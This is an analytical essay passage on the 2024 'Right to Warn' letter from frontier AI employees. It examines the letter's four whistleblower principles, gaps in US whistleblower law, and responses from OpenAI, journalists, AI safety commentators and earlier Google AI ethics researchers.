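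The New York Post's print headline on 5 June was "DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT", but Barrabi (2024) gave the full list of risks in his third paragraph. Three undated articles follow a similar pattern, with extinction in the headline and all three kinds of risk by the third paragraph: Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight*, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* and Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*. These outlets therefore reduced the letter to extinction mainly for people who read only the headline.

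The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), an entry in its database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that omits more of the letter's listed risks, mentioning neither inequality nor misinformation. The summary also attributes Kokotajlo's own estimate of up to a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe or extinction to the whole group, although the letter contains no probability.

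## The four demands and the gap they address in US law

The signers asked companies to adopt four principles voluntarily. Each is a single sentence, except the last, which has three more explaining when an employee may go public. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines several terms that the letter leaves open and uses a fictional company, AICorp, to illustrate good and bad conduct. He calls the four demands "principles, not laws" and expects companies to work out the details, but he thinks employees and the public could tell whether a company was broadly following them. His commentary is the best guide to what the signers meant, though he wrote it as his own view.

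### Criticism, anonymous reports and open debate

Under principle 1, a company could not forbid risk-related criticism in new agreements or enforce existing clauses that do. It also could not punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering covers more than cancelling, so a company that let a former employee keep her shares but excluded her from every sale would probably break the principle.

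A company that releases people from non-disparagement agreements may also need to tell them they can discuss those agreements. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, wrote in a comment reproduced on thezvi that OpenAI had released him from his, but he thought he was still barred from mentioning that it had existed. He didn't talk about it until the company gave him permission.

Saunders quotes principle 1 without the words "risk-related", perhaps from an earlier draft. The published version is narrower and would let a company keep forbidding complaints about, for example, its managers' pay. He also says the principle covers only opinions and public information. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit release and later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, doubted that non-disparagement clauses were the main obstacle. In her comment on thezvi, she considered confidentiality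 agreements and informal pressure more important, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate on research.

Principle 2 is meant to get confidential information to people who can assess it. A company would set up an anonymous process for current and former employees to reach its board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". A hotline to the company's own lawyers would not be enough. In Saunders's good example, AICorp lets an employee report at the same time to every board member, to someone at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) where relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. In his bad example, a phone line leads to a single board member, who can identify the caller and may suppress anything embarrassing.

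The signers don't explain what would make a reporting process "verifiably" anonymous. An employee needs to check that the process is anonymous before she reports, when she may have only the company's word for it. An outside body could run the system, or independent experts could inspect it, but the content of a report may still identify her. If only four people knew about a failed test, the company could narrow the source of a report about it to those four.

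"Appropriate" is just as open, because the signers don't name an independent organisation or say who should choose one. Saunders wants a body that has no incentive from the company to play problems down but must still protect the confidential information it receives. Ideally, it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that several people had raised concerns and that the company was behaving irresponsibly. That would be difficult for a body that depended on the company for funding. The reference to "regulators" was also rather optimistic, since the United States had no dedicated AI regulator in June 2024.

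Principle 3 asks companies to "support a culture of open criticism" and let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected". Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from the much larger category of confidential information. He defines a trade secret as knowledge of how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Internal discussions are confidential but usually aren't trade secrets. He thinks an employee should be able to tell outsiders, for example, if people at the company openly said they didn't care whether its AI systems made fair decisions.

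*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that US law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Companies could try to argue that unflattering safety results meet this definition.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has a culture of open criticism. Saunders imagines AICorp inviting staff to post every month about how its safety work is going, then quietly reprimanding those who post anything negative. To an outsider, AICorp would look much like a company whose safety work was going well. He doesn't want the principle to protect everything, though, such as an employee using the invitation to attack her manager. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but wished everyone "good luck with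 the third".

| Principle | Information covered, according to Saunders | Possible recipients | Words left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone | "Hindering" |
| 2. Anonymous process | Confidential information related to a concern | Board, regulators, independent organisation | "Verifiably", "appropriate", "relevant expertise" |
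| 3. Open criticism | The same, without trade secrets and other intellectual property | Board, regulators, independent organisation, public | "Culture", "appropriately protected" |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure | All confidential information related to a concern | Public | "Adequate", "failed", "unnecessarily" |

### When an employee could go public

Principle 4 asks the most of a company, because it can cover even trade secrets. It is a conditional:

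- As long as no adequate anonymous process exists, employees may take their concerns to the public.
- Once an adequate process exists, they should use it first.
- If it fails, they may go public, and the company will not retaliate.

Under the principle, employees should always avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They may take concerns straight to the press unless the company has a working process for raising them, which gives the company a good reason to build one.

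Under principle 4, employees should "retain their freedom" to go public until an internal process exists. But people bound by broad confidentiality agreements had no such freedom, so the signers were asking for a new permission. Principle 4 also overlaps with principle 3. On Saunders's reading, principle 3 would let an employee publish a confidential fact that isn't a trade secret, and it doesn't mention trying anything else first. Under principle 4, concerns should go through the internal process once there is one, so an employee and a company could each quote the letter in support of their position.

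The signers also don't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The company has an interest in finding that its process works, and an employee whose warning it rejected may be too quick to conclude that the process failed. Saunders offers a deadline as a partial solution. In his example, AICorp's policy gives it 30 days to tell Eve, an employee, how it will address her concern. She hears nothing in that time, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible.

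Eve's case is simple because AICorp's silence is easy to establish. It would be harder if AICorp answered on the twenty-ninth day that it had investigated and found no problem, or if it planned to release the model within a week. The independent organisation would be a natural judge of such disputes, but the signers didn't give it that role.

In practice, the employee would have to decide for herself whether the process has failed and find out later whether anyone agreed. Saunders seems to accept this, since he wants companies not to retaliate against people who go public claiming that it has failed. He has no sympathy for an employee who posts a rant containing intellectual property without ever trying a working process.

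### US law in June 2024

The signers turned to voluntary promises partly because they thought ordinary whistleblower protections covered little besides illegal activity. A month after the letter, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) cited it to support a stronger claim that employees and contracted evaluators of AI companies had no whistleblower protections at all. That claim was too strong, because several US laws could make an AI employee's report a protected disclosure, meaning one for which the law forbids retaliation, depending on what she reported, to whom, and what she reasonably believed.

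No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Stephen Kohn, whose law firm soon afterwards wrote to the SEC on behalf of OpenAI whistleblowers, told TechTarget that there were about 60 federal whistleblower laws, on subjects from meat safety to tax evasion. An AI employee who wanted protection had to find one that applied.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects people who report corporate fraud. OSHA's copy of the relevant section, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, shows that it applies to companies with publicly registered securities, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors. An employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules or fraud against shareholders. She can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If the company fires her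 for reporting, she has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor and can win back her job and lost pay. No contract can waive these rights. But OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in June 2024. Google DeepMind's US staff had a better claim because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, but the law would still protect them only for reporting fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

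Protection under the Dodd-Frank Act depends less on whether a company is listed, but the act is stricter about where the report goes. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in 2018 that the act's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who hasn't reported a securities violation to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The Court rejected a broader reading that would have covered internal reports, as Vanatko (2018) explained to Congress in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*. Dodd-Frank would therefore not protect an employee who told only her manager about a fraud, even if she was right.

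For most people working on frontier models, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code mattered more. LawAI considers it the most important existing protection, because most of the companies have their headquarters in the state. It covers violations of federal and state statutes and of federal, state and local rules. Under the text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), an employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Her employer may not adopt a policy that prevents such reports. But the section doesn't protect reports to the press, and it allows employers to act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

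The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly makes up for that exception. It gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI describes the immunity as covering civil and criminal liability. It would stop the company from winning damages over the disclosure, but the employee might still lose their job.

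Federal employees had protections closer to what the signers wanted. They can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law, according to *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a notice from the US Trade and Development Agency. Congress extended whistleblower protections to government contractors in a pilot programme that began with a 2013 defence act, and made them permanent in 2016, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that public-sector protections may sometimes apply to private employees when the government buys AI from their company. Most people training a commercial chatbot probably couldn't rely on these protections.

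Lawmakers had also protected warnings about lawful dangers in a few private industries. Railroad workers, for example, can report hazardous safety or security conditions (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). California's standard notice to employees, in CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act*, also lists unsafe working conditions as reportable, though this concerns the safety of employees rather than the public. Most state laws cover only legal violations. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) named New York as the exception, while AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) said "only a few states" used the danger standard.

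Judge-made law complicates the signers' claim further. In the week of the letter, Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, recognise a public policy exception that can protect whistleblowers without proof of a violation. He thought it should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about something catastrophic. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, was more pessimistic about federal law, which he thought offered little unless an employee could fit her concern into an area such as securities fraud. Both could be right, because Kohn was talking about state law.

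Kohn's exception is hard to rely on, however, because employees need to know whether it will protect them before they risk their jobs. LawAI agrees that judges often protect whistleblowing that improves public safety, but warns that rulings are difficult to predict even with a lawyer's help. The exception also mainly limits firing, so it offers less to former employees, who made up eight of the thirteen signers.

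The signers were therefore right about the laws most relevant to them, but those laws' focus on illegal conduct was only part of the problem. Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 do not protect disclosures to journalists, even about plainly illegal conduct. New regulation would help with risks that break no law. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that once rules specify which actions are illegal, ordinary protections would cover reports about them, though it expects that some novel risks may need additional protection. But new regulation alone would not give anyone a right to go to the press.

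### Two discoveries at one company

Suppose Ana and Ben work in California for the same private frontier AI company in June 2024. Ana finds that a model the company sells for screening job applications marks women down because of their sex. Ben finds that the company released a chatbot without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, although the company's safety policy promised that test.

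Ana has a fairly ordinary whistleblower case. Sex discrimination in hiring is illegal, and she doesn't have to prove it before she reports it. Section 1102.5 applies even if the customer, rather than her employer, is breaking the law. She can tell her manager or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. If she goes to a newspaper instead, the section doesn't protect her.

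She should also be careful about what she hands over. The pattern of rejected applications may be enough. The model's code is likely to be a trade secret, so she should show it only to an official or a lawyer, in confidence. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests whistleblowing as a way to expose algorithmic discrimination, partly because trade secrecy can keep the evidence from outsiders.

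Ben's discovery could matter to far more people, but he has less protection. No US law required the company to run the test, so it broke a promise but not the law. Section 1102.5 would probably not cover him if he told the government, or even his own manager.

He would be better protected if the company had told investors that it ran the test, because he could then report possible securities fraud to the SEC and Dodd-Frank would cover him. Rapp told TechTarget that an employee might have protection for reporting the fraud but none for reporting the catastrophic risk. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* likewise describes AI staff as having to make their concerns relevant to securities law. A false statement to consumers or a federal agency might also be illegal, in which case section 1102.5 could apply. But Bullock and Arnold find it highly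 uncertain that a company breaks the law by publicly misrepresenting its safety tests, and they doubt that an employee fired for telling the government about it would have any legal recourse.

Even the federal employees' standard might not protect Ben. LawAI gives the example of a company that tests a model, learns that it can help with bioweapons, and releases it anyway. An employee there could point to a test result, but Ben can only say that nobody checked, and a court might not regard that as a "specific" danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* expects AI employees in general to have trouble with this wording, because experts disagree about the risks and their timing is hard to predict. It mentions a proposal that would suit Ben much better, which is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

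| Recipient | Ana: discrimination in a hiring model | Ben: skipped bioweapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Section 1102.5 protects her | Probably no statutory protection, unless the company broke a law |
| Government agency | Section 1102.5 protects her | Probably no statutory protection, unless the company broke a law |
| SEC | Dodd-Frank protects her only if she reports a securities violation too | Dodd-Frank protects him if he reports that the company misled investors |
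| Journalist | None of the three statutes protects her | None of the three statutes protects him |

A company that accepted the four principles would have to treat Ana and Ben alike. Both could report anonymously to the board, a regulator and the independent organisation. On Saunders's reading of principle 3, Ben could also tell the public that the company had skipped the test, since this would not help anyone copy the model. He would need principle 4 if he had to reveal technical secrets to make his case, or if the company insisted he try its internal process first.

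### The objection from Joshua Achiam

Principle 4 also drew criticism from people who took AI risk seriously. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signers that they were making "a serious error", in posts reproduced on thezvi. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he thought the proposed policy amounted to "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", limited only by the employee's judgement. He also thought that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous even if the employee meant well.

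A whistleblower law that protected too many disclosures could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to reproduce a dangerous capability, as LawAI warns, or let companies obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. The signers' rule against unnecessary disclosure would reduce these risks, but an employee who misjudged what was necessary could not take the information back.

Achiam also worried about trust within the companies. He said that people who cared about AGI risk had always been free to discuss it in public, with company leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. If they now reserved the right to share such information, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings and involving them in sensitive decisions, and safety staff would have less chance to prevent a bad launch. Barnes's account partly supports this. She wrote that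 signing OpenAI's agreement had probably influenced her because she wanted AI companies to be able to trust her with confidential information. But the informal pressure she described suggests that public criticism was less free than Achiam claimed, and Mowshowitz also doubted that confidentiality was the only limit.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who was not a named signer, replied that colleagues had sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might delay or stop one. They did so because they didn't want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will listen to a colleague who may object. But she was describing objections made inside the company, so her experience doesn't show how colleagues would act if they thought she might go to a reporter.

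The signers replied that they wanted a procedure people would use, with public disclosure as the fallback. Mowshowitz attributed this view to both Saunders and Ziegler on thezvi, and added that companies, or at least OpenAI, would probably not create such a procedure unless failing to do so had consequences. The phrase "at will" is therefore unfair to the letter, at least where a good process exists. Achiam's point about judgement was stronger, because the signers let the employee decide when the process had failed.

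Hilton based his case for the letter on the promises companies make. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, thorough and well drafted. But the company was under commercial pressure, and the teams responsible might not get enough time to do the work properly. An employee who found that OpenAI had broken such a commitment could tell only the company itself.

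Achiam's alternative, a narrower policy that would protect only discussions of risk that don't reveal confidential material, has the same weakness. It would let Ben say that skipping safety tests is dangerous, but not that his employer had skipped one.

Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He rejected the charge of carte blanche but thought principle 4 went too far, partly because he wouldn't believe any company's promise not to retaliate. He distinguished between firing an employee, taking her equity and suing her. He thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people who raised the alarm. In a sufficiently serious case, he argued, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. This approach would probably keep leaks rare, as Achiam wanted, but it depends on employees being willing to lose their jobs.

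## How the companies, the press and AI safety researchers responded

OpenAI responded on the day the letter came out. Its spokespeople told several outlets, in nearly the same words, that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments, civil society and other communities. OpenAI mentioned none of the letter's four principles in the statement. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, called it a "non-response".

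OpenAI gave some reporters more detail, and the fullest account is in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. It said it had a history of holding technology back until the necessary safeguards existed, supported government regulation, and had released all former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. It objected only on confidentiality, saying disclosures might help "bad actors" and weaken America's lead in AI. In the Bloomberg report that The Financial Gazette carried, OpenAI added that staff could raise concerns at regular question sessions with the board and during leaders' office hours.

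| Principle | What OpenAI said in June 2024 | How far it met the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | It had released former employees and changed its exit paperwork | Mostly accepted, with nothing on access to share sales |
| 2. Anonymous process | It had a hotline and a safety committee | Partly accepted, with nothing on regulators or an independent organisation |
| 3. Open criticism | Debate was crucial | Accepted in general terms, with nothing on what employees could tell outsiders |
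| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure | Discussion must not endanger the security of its technology | Refused in effect |

Even the concession on principle 1 was incomplete. OpenAI had told some former employees only that it "does not intend to enforce" their agreements, which Mowshowitz considered very different from revoking them. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, however, said in a comment reproduced on thezvi that she was confident OpenAI had widely retracted the contract, because about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier all told her the company had released them. But another former employee had asked in late May whether OpenAI would ever exclude anyone from a share sale, and he was still waiting for an answer when CNBC reported on his case.

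Hilton also credited OpenAI with a change that received less attention. The company had recently withdrawn a clause in its hiring agreements under which employees could lose their vested equity if they were fired for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. This removed one of the penalties that principle 4 was meant to rule out.

The company's answer on principle 2 relied on bodies that Saunders didn't trust. He told TIME that Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight" and sat on both the board and the new safety committee, where "nobody can say no to him". The board had a much higher opinion of Altman. Two of its new members had called him "highly forthcoming", and the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated his dismissal in November 2023, had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". But neither judgement resolves Saunders's practical concern that an employee worried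 about one of Altman's decisions would have been reporting it to groups that included him.

Google declined to comment to the New York Times, a response that Mowshowitz liked better than OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind had still made no public comment when TIME published its interviews with Saunders and Kokotajlo. Neither Google nor Anthropic immediately replied to the Washington Post, whose report Stars and Stripes (2024) reprinted. The closest thing to a response from Anthropic came from Amanda Askell, who wrote on her own account that the company had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on testing and safeguards, and that she thought this was good. The hotline covered less than the signers wanted, because a risk can be serious without breaching a company's own policy.

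Anthropic's leaders may have had a particular reason for caution. Several had come from OpenAI, and Piper wrote in a comment on thezvi that they probably had mutual non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI had not cancelled in May. There is no evidence that this explains the company's silence.

### A demand on the industry, reported as a charge against OpenAI

Google and Anthropic could stay quiet partly because few reporters treated the letter as addressed to them. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* names no company in its argument. OpenAI appears only in the signers' affiliations and as the source of a quotation in the references. But VentureBeat's headline was about OpenAI researchers slamming their company. The headline on a PBS interview by Bennett and Hudgins was about OpenAI employees warning that the company wasn't doing enough to control AI's dangers, although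 the introduction also mentioned its rivals. The Washington Times (2024) wrongly reported that the signers had said the culture "at companies like OpenAI" must change. Axios correctly described the demands as applying to all companies building advanced AI.

Sympathetic outlets also stated the letter's claims more strongly than the signers had. On 7 June the Center for Humane Technology, a technology nonprofit, published a podcast interview with Saunders, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). Its introduction described the letter as accusing leading companies of "prioritizing profits over safety". The signers had made the more careful claim that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, which a company could still resist.

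The misreading is easy to understand. Kokotajlo's accusations appeared in the New York Times on the same day, eleven of the thirteen signers came from OpenAI, and the scandal over its exit agreements was less than three weeks old. The signers' own explanations also contributed. Saunders's commentary on the four principles illustrates almost everything with the fictional AICorp, but its one real example of bad conduct is OpenAI's exit agreements. Nanda had signed partly to avoid singling out OpenAI, but the news and his fellow signers both drew attention to it.

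In an 8 August letter to Altman, published by Senator Warren's office, Warren and Trahan wrote that current and former OpenAI employees had "published an open letter announcing they had 'lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly'". The open letter contains no such statement, and it appeared in June, not "last month" as the lawmakers wrote. Their footnote cites the New York Times article, and in the NZ Herald reprint the words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he quit in April. The lawmakers' questions to Altman didn't depend on the quotation.

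### Newton's criticism

Casey Newton thought the signers' accusations against OpenAI didn't go far enough. In Platformer on the day the letter was published, he wrote that they fit a pattern he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding. Some of them speak out, and the company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Newton sympathized with people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, because journalists often do the same.

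Newton still found the charges "thin". Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was the story about Bing in India, and Microsoft denied it. Newton also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their general worries to particular products and policy decisions, and have "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like. He therefore called the letter a Rorschach test. Readers who believed in existential risk would welcome it as evidence that some insiders agreed, and everyone else would see "AI doomers" again predicting disaster without compelling evidence.

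Newton described the letter's contents accurately, but it is less clear that they were a fault. The signers were asking for permission to speak, which doesn't depend on any one theory of safe development. The signers from Google DeepMind would also have found it hard to endorse a list of charges against OpenAI. But the letter asked companies to tolerate leaks of confidential information in some circumstances, which has real drawbacks, and a reader could reasonably ask for some indication that there was anything worth leaking.

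Newton's case was weaker on the harms of language models, which he wrote in Platformer had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". He mentioned OpenAI's recent report on covert influence operations that used its products, and found little of note in it. But OpenAI wrote that report itself, and the signers objected to relying on a company's own account of how people misuse its products.

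Later events also weakened his main example. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft eventually admitted the unapproved test. They don't say whether Microsoft also accepted the rest of Kokotajlo's allegation in the NZ Herald reprint, that the joint safety board did nothing to stop a wider release even after reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users.

### What the signers could have said

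Newton acknowledged that the letter may have lacked detail because the signers' contracts forbade it. Saunders and Kokotajlo told TIME that even without the non-disparagement terms, broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to talk about their concerns. Saunders argued that nobody can hold an organisation accountable unless people can share information about its mistakes, "and right now that is not the case".

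This explanation can be tested against the kinds of information Saunders distinguishes in his commentary. Public facts and personal opinions are not confidential, and the signers could have used many more of them. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Aschenbrenner, a former member, said in an interview summarised by thezvi that the company had broken this promise. The signers could have asked OpenAI to publish how much the team had received, without revealing anything themselves.

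The signers could also have described what safe development would require. On the same day, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the difficulty of making such systems follow human intentions. Newton thought its hypotheses were still untestable but preferred it to the letter because it gave a fuller view of the problem. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI and presumably still owed it confidentiality, so contracts can't explain why the signers offered no such account. They may have wanted to keep the letter short or avoid arguing among themselves.

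The contracts matter more for internal facts that wouldn't help anyone copy a model, such as who approved a release or what the chief executive said in a meeting. Saunders counts these as confidential, but the signers revealed a few of them. Besides the Bing story, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. In August he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still at OpenAI. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI's exit release, which he had refused to sign, treated staffing as proprietary information.

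Saunders also became more specific that September, when he told the Senate that the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024). A hearing may have felt safer than an interview, and by then several months had passed without any public sign that OpenAI would sue its critics. The signers couldn't have known that in June. Their contracts therefore explain some of their caution, but they could have said more, at a risk that was hard to judge.

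Anonymity was probably another obstacle, since a specific detail might have identified the four signers who still worked at OpenAI. The signers may also have had no dramatic secret to reveal. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*, a commentary in favour of the letter, concluded that safety staff had left OpenAI because they feared its processes might miss future dangers, not because of a hidden breakthrough. If that is right, the signers' best evidence would have been mundane, such as shortened tests and refused requests for computing power. Such evidence is hard to prove without internal documents, and Newton might not have found it exciting either.

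### Disagreement within AI safety

Newton expected people who feared existential risk from AI to welcome the letter, and some did. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed it, told The Drum that OpenAI could no longer tell governments, "Trust us, we're the experts and we know what we're doing." Tolga Bilge, in a post quoted on thezvi, thought it remarkable that four current OpenAI employees had signed and took it as a sign of how much dissent remained there. Mowshowitz pointed out that the four were a small percentage of OpenAI's staff.

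Jeffrey Ladish, another supporter quoted on thezvi, found the letter heartening because he had been frustrated that hardly anyone from OpenAI explained the dispute when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He had blamed this mostly on social pressure, but now thought the exit agreements had been an even bigger factor. The agreements can only be part of the explanation, because they bound people who had left, and most of those who could have explained the crisis still worked there.

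Others who took the risks seriously thought the signers had asked for too much. In a post quoted by TIME, Joshua Achiam called the letter "a massive crack" in the trust that safety work at OpenAI depended on. TIME's reporters replied that this argument partly relies on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question. A commentator called Anton summarised the signers as claiming a right to leak to anyone they liked "if the vibes are off". Mowshowitz answered on thezvi that the signers were "absolutely not asking for that".

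Mowshowitz described his own position as "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn", with the employee bearing the consequences. Ideally, he wanted a regulator that could receive employees' warnings in confidence if a company's own procedure failed. He blamed OpenAI for making the letter necessary, and described it as what happens after a company has shown itself untrustworthy and very willing to retaliate.

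He doubted that any company would keep a promise not to retaliate, which also suggests that the demands were too weak, since all four were voluntary. The signers would probably have agreed. Saunders told TIME that a company building AGI in the public interest needs outside oversight strong enough that "it would not matter who is in the CEO's chair". Kokotajlo's group was also calling on lawmakers to regulate the industry, according to the NZ Herald reprint. They asked for promises because companies could make them immediately.

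Beth Barnes's comments on OpenAI's exit agreements suggest the signers may have chosen the wrong target. The informal pressures she listed on thezvi included companies firing a critic's colleagues or making their lives harder, and lying to staff about the critic's conduct. She also thought many researchers kept quiet because they wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Principle 1 protects a critic's equity but not her colleagues' jobs, and no company policy could do much about a researcher's wish to seem neutral.

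A member of the team that runs LessWrong questioned openness as a remedy, though he was commenting on a later essay by Saunders, *Principles for the AGI Race*, rather than on the letter. He worried about organisations that communicate less and less until everything they say passes through a public relations department. He preferred that a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, examine an organisation closely, in a way that outsiders could follow.

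OpenAI had already tried something like a small group of trusted evaluators with its nonprofit board. Helen Toner, a former member, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said it was "basically just impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working, according to Stars and Stripes. If her account is accurate, such a group also needs employees who are free to tell it what is going on.

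Almost all of these reactions came from people already worried about advanced AI. In his explanation of the letter, reproduced on thezvi, Hilton wrote that he also wanted support from the FAccT and open-source communities, because he didn't believe the problem was "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm".

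## How AI ethics researchers responded, and their own demand of 2021

AI ethics researchers already knew the problem the signers described. In March 2021, Google employees had asked lawmakers to protect AI researchers who speak out about harmful technology. Google had just parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

### The dismissals at Google

Mitchell founded the team and hired Gebru, who had exposed bias in facial analysis systems, to co-lead it. In 2020 they helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of system later used for ChatGPT. It discussed the models' environmental harm and the difficulty of finding their biases. Google's search engine already relied on such a model. According to Brown, in *Ex-Google researcher*, the company told Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove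 her and her Google colleagues' names. In an email to staff quoted by Fortune (2020), Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, complained that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on reducing the harms it described.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and made the review process more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave once she had prepared her team. In December 2020 Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her, which seems closer to what happened, since she had proposed to leave later and only if Google refused her terms.

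Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after she had openly criticised its treatment of Gebru. Mitchell said on Twitter that she had sent Google an email linking Gebru's departure to sexism and discrimination, and then promptly lost access to her work account. Google said she had violated company policies. Inside Higher Ed cites an earlier Axios report that the company was investigating Mitchell for collecting information about how it had treated Gebru.

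In both cases Google denied that it had punished someone for criticism. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI later disagreed in much the same way about why he had lost his job. Google had also had an earlier dispute with Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a large staff walkout in 2018. She wrote in 2019 that the company had told her to give up her AI ethics work if she wanted to stay (Fortune, 2019).

### The letter of March 2021

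On 8 March 2021 Google Walkout for Change, an employee group formed in 2018, published an open letter in support of Gebru, Mitchell and their team. The employees called the legal infrastructure for whistleblowing at technology companies "wholly insufficient" and wanted state and national lawmakers to strengthen it (Schweller, 2021, *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers*). They also wanted academic conferences to reject papers that corporate lawyers had edited, and universities to refuse Google's money until the company accepted research standards that outsiders could enforce.

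The idea of protecting AI whistleblowers already had some support. Days before she left Google, Gebru had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on regulation to protect people in AI ethics who spoke out. According to VentureBeat, a week before the employees' letter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended government protection for workers with concerns about "irresponsible AI development". Sonia Katyal, a Berkeley law professor who had studied the subject in 2019, feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then silence them.

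| | Google employees, March 2021 | *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named | "Harmful technology" and abuses by the companies that make it | Inequality, manipulation, misinformation, loss of control, extinction |
| Addressee | Lawmakers, conferences and universities | AI companies |
| Remedy | Stronger whistleblower law; outside pressure on Google's research | Four voluntary principles |
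| Support | An employee group, after thousands had signed an earlier letter for Gebru | Thirteen signers and three endorsers |

The Google employees had given up on the company, which they wrote was "not committed to making itself better", so they asked outsiders to constrain it. The 2024 signers also distrusted corporate governance, but they asked the companies for promises. It is a little odd that the group worried about human extinction chose the milder remedy, even if they did so for speed.

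The earlier group also had some leverage. FAccT, a conference whose researchers wrote a statement that the 2024 signers later cited, had just suspended Google's sponsorship, though Google's researchers could still attend and present their work. The Stochastic Parrots paper came out at the conference that week without any Google authors, although VentureBeat had obtained a copy that named Mitchell and three other members of her team.

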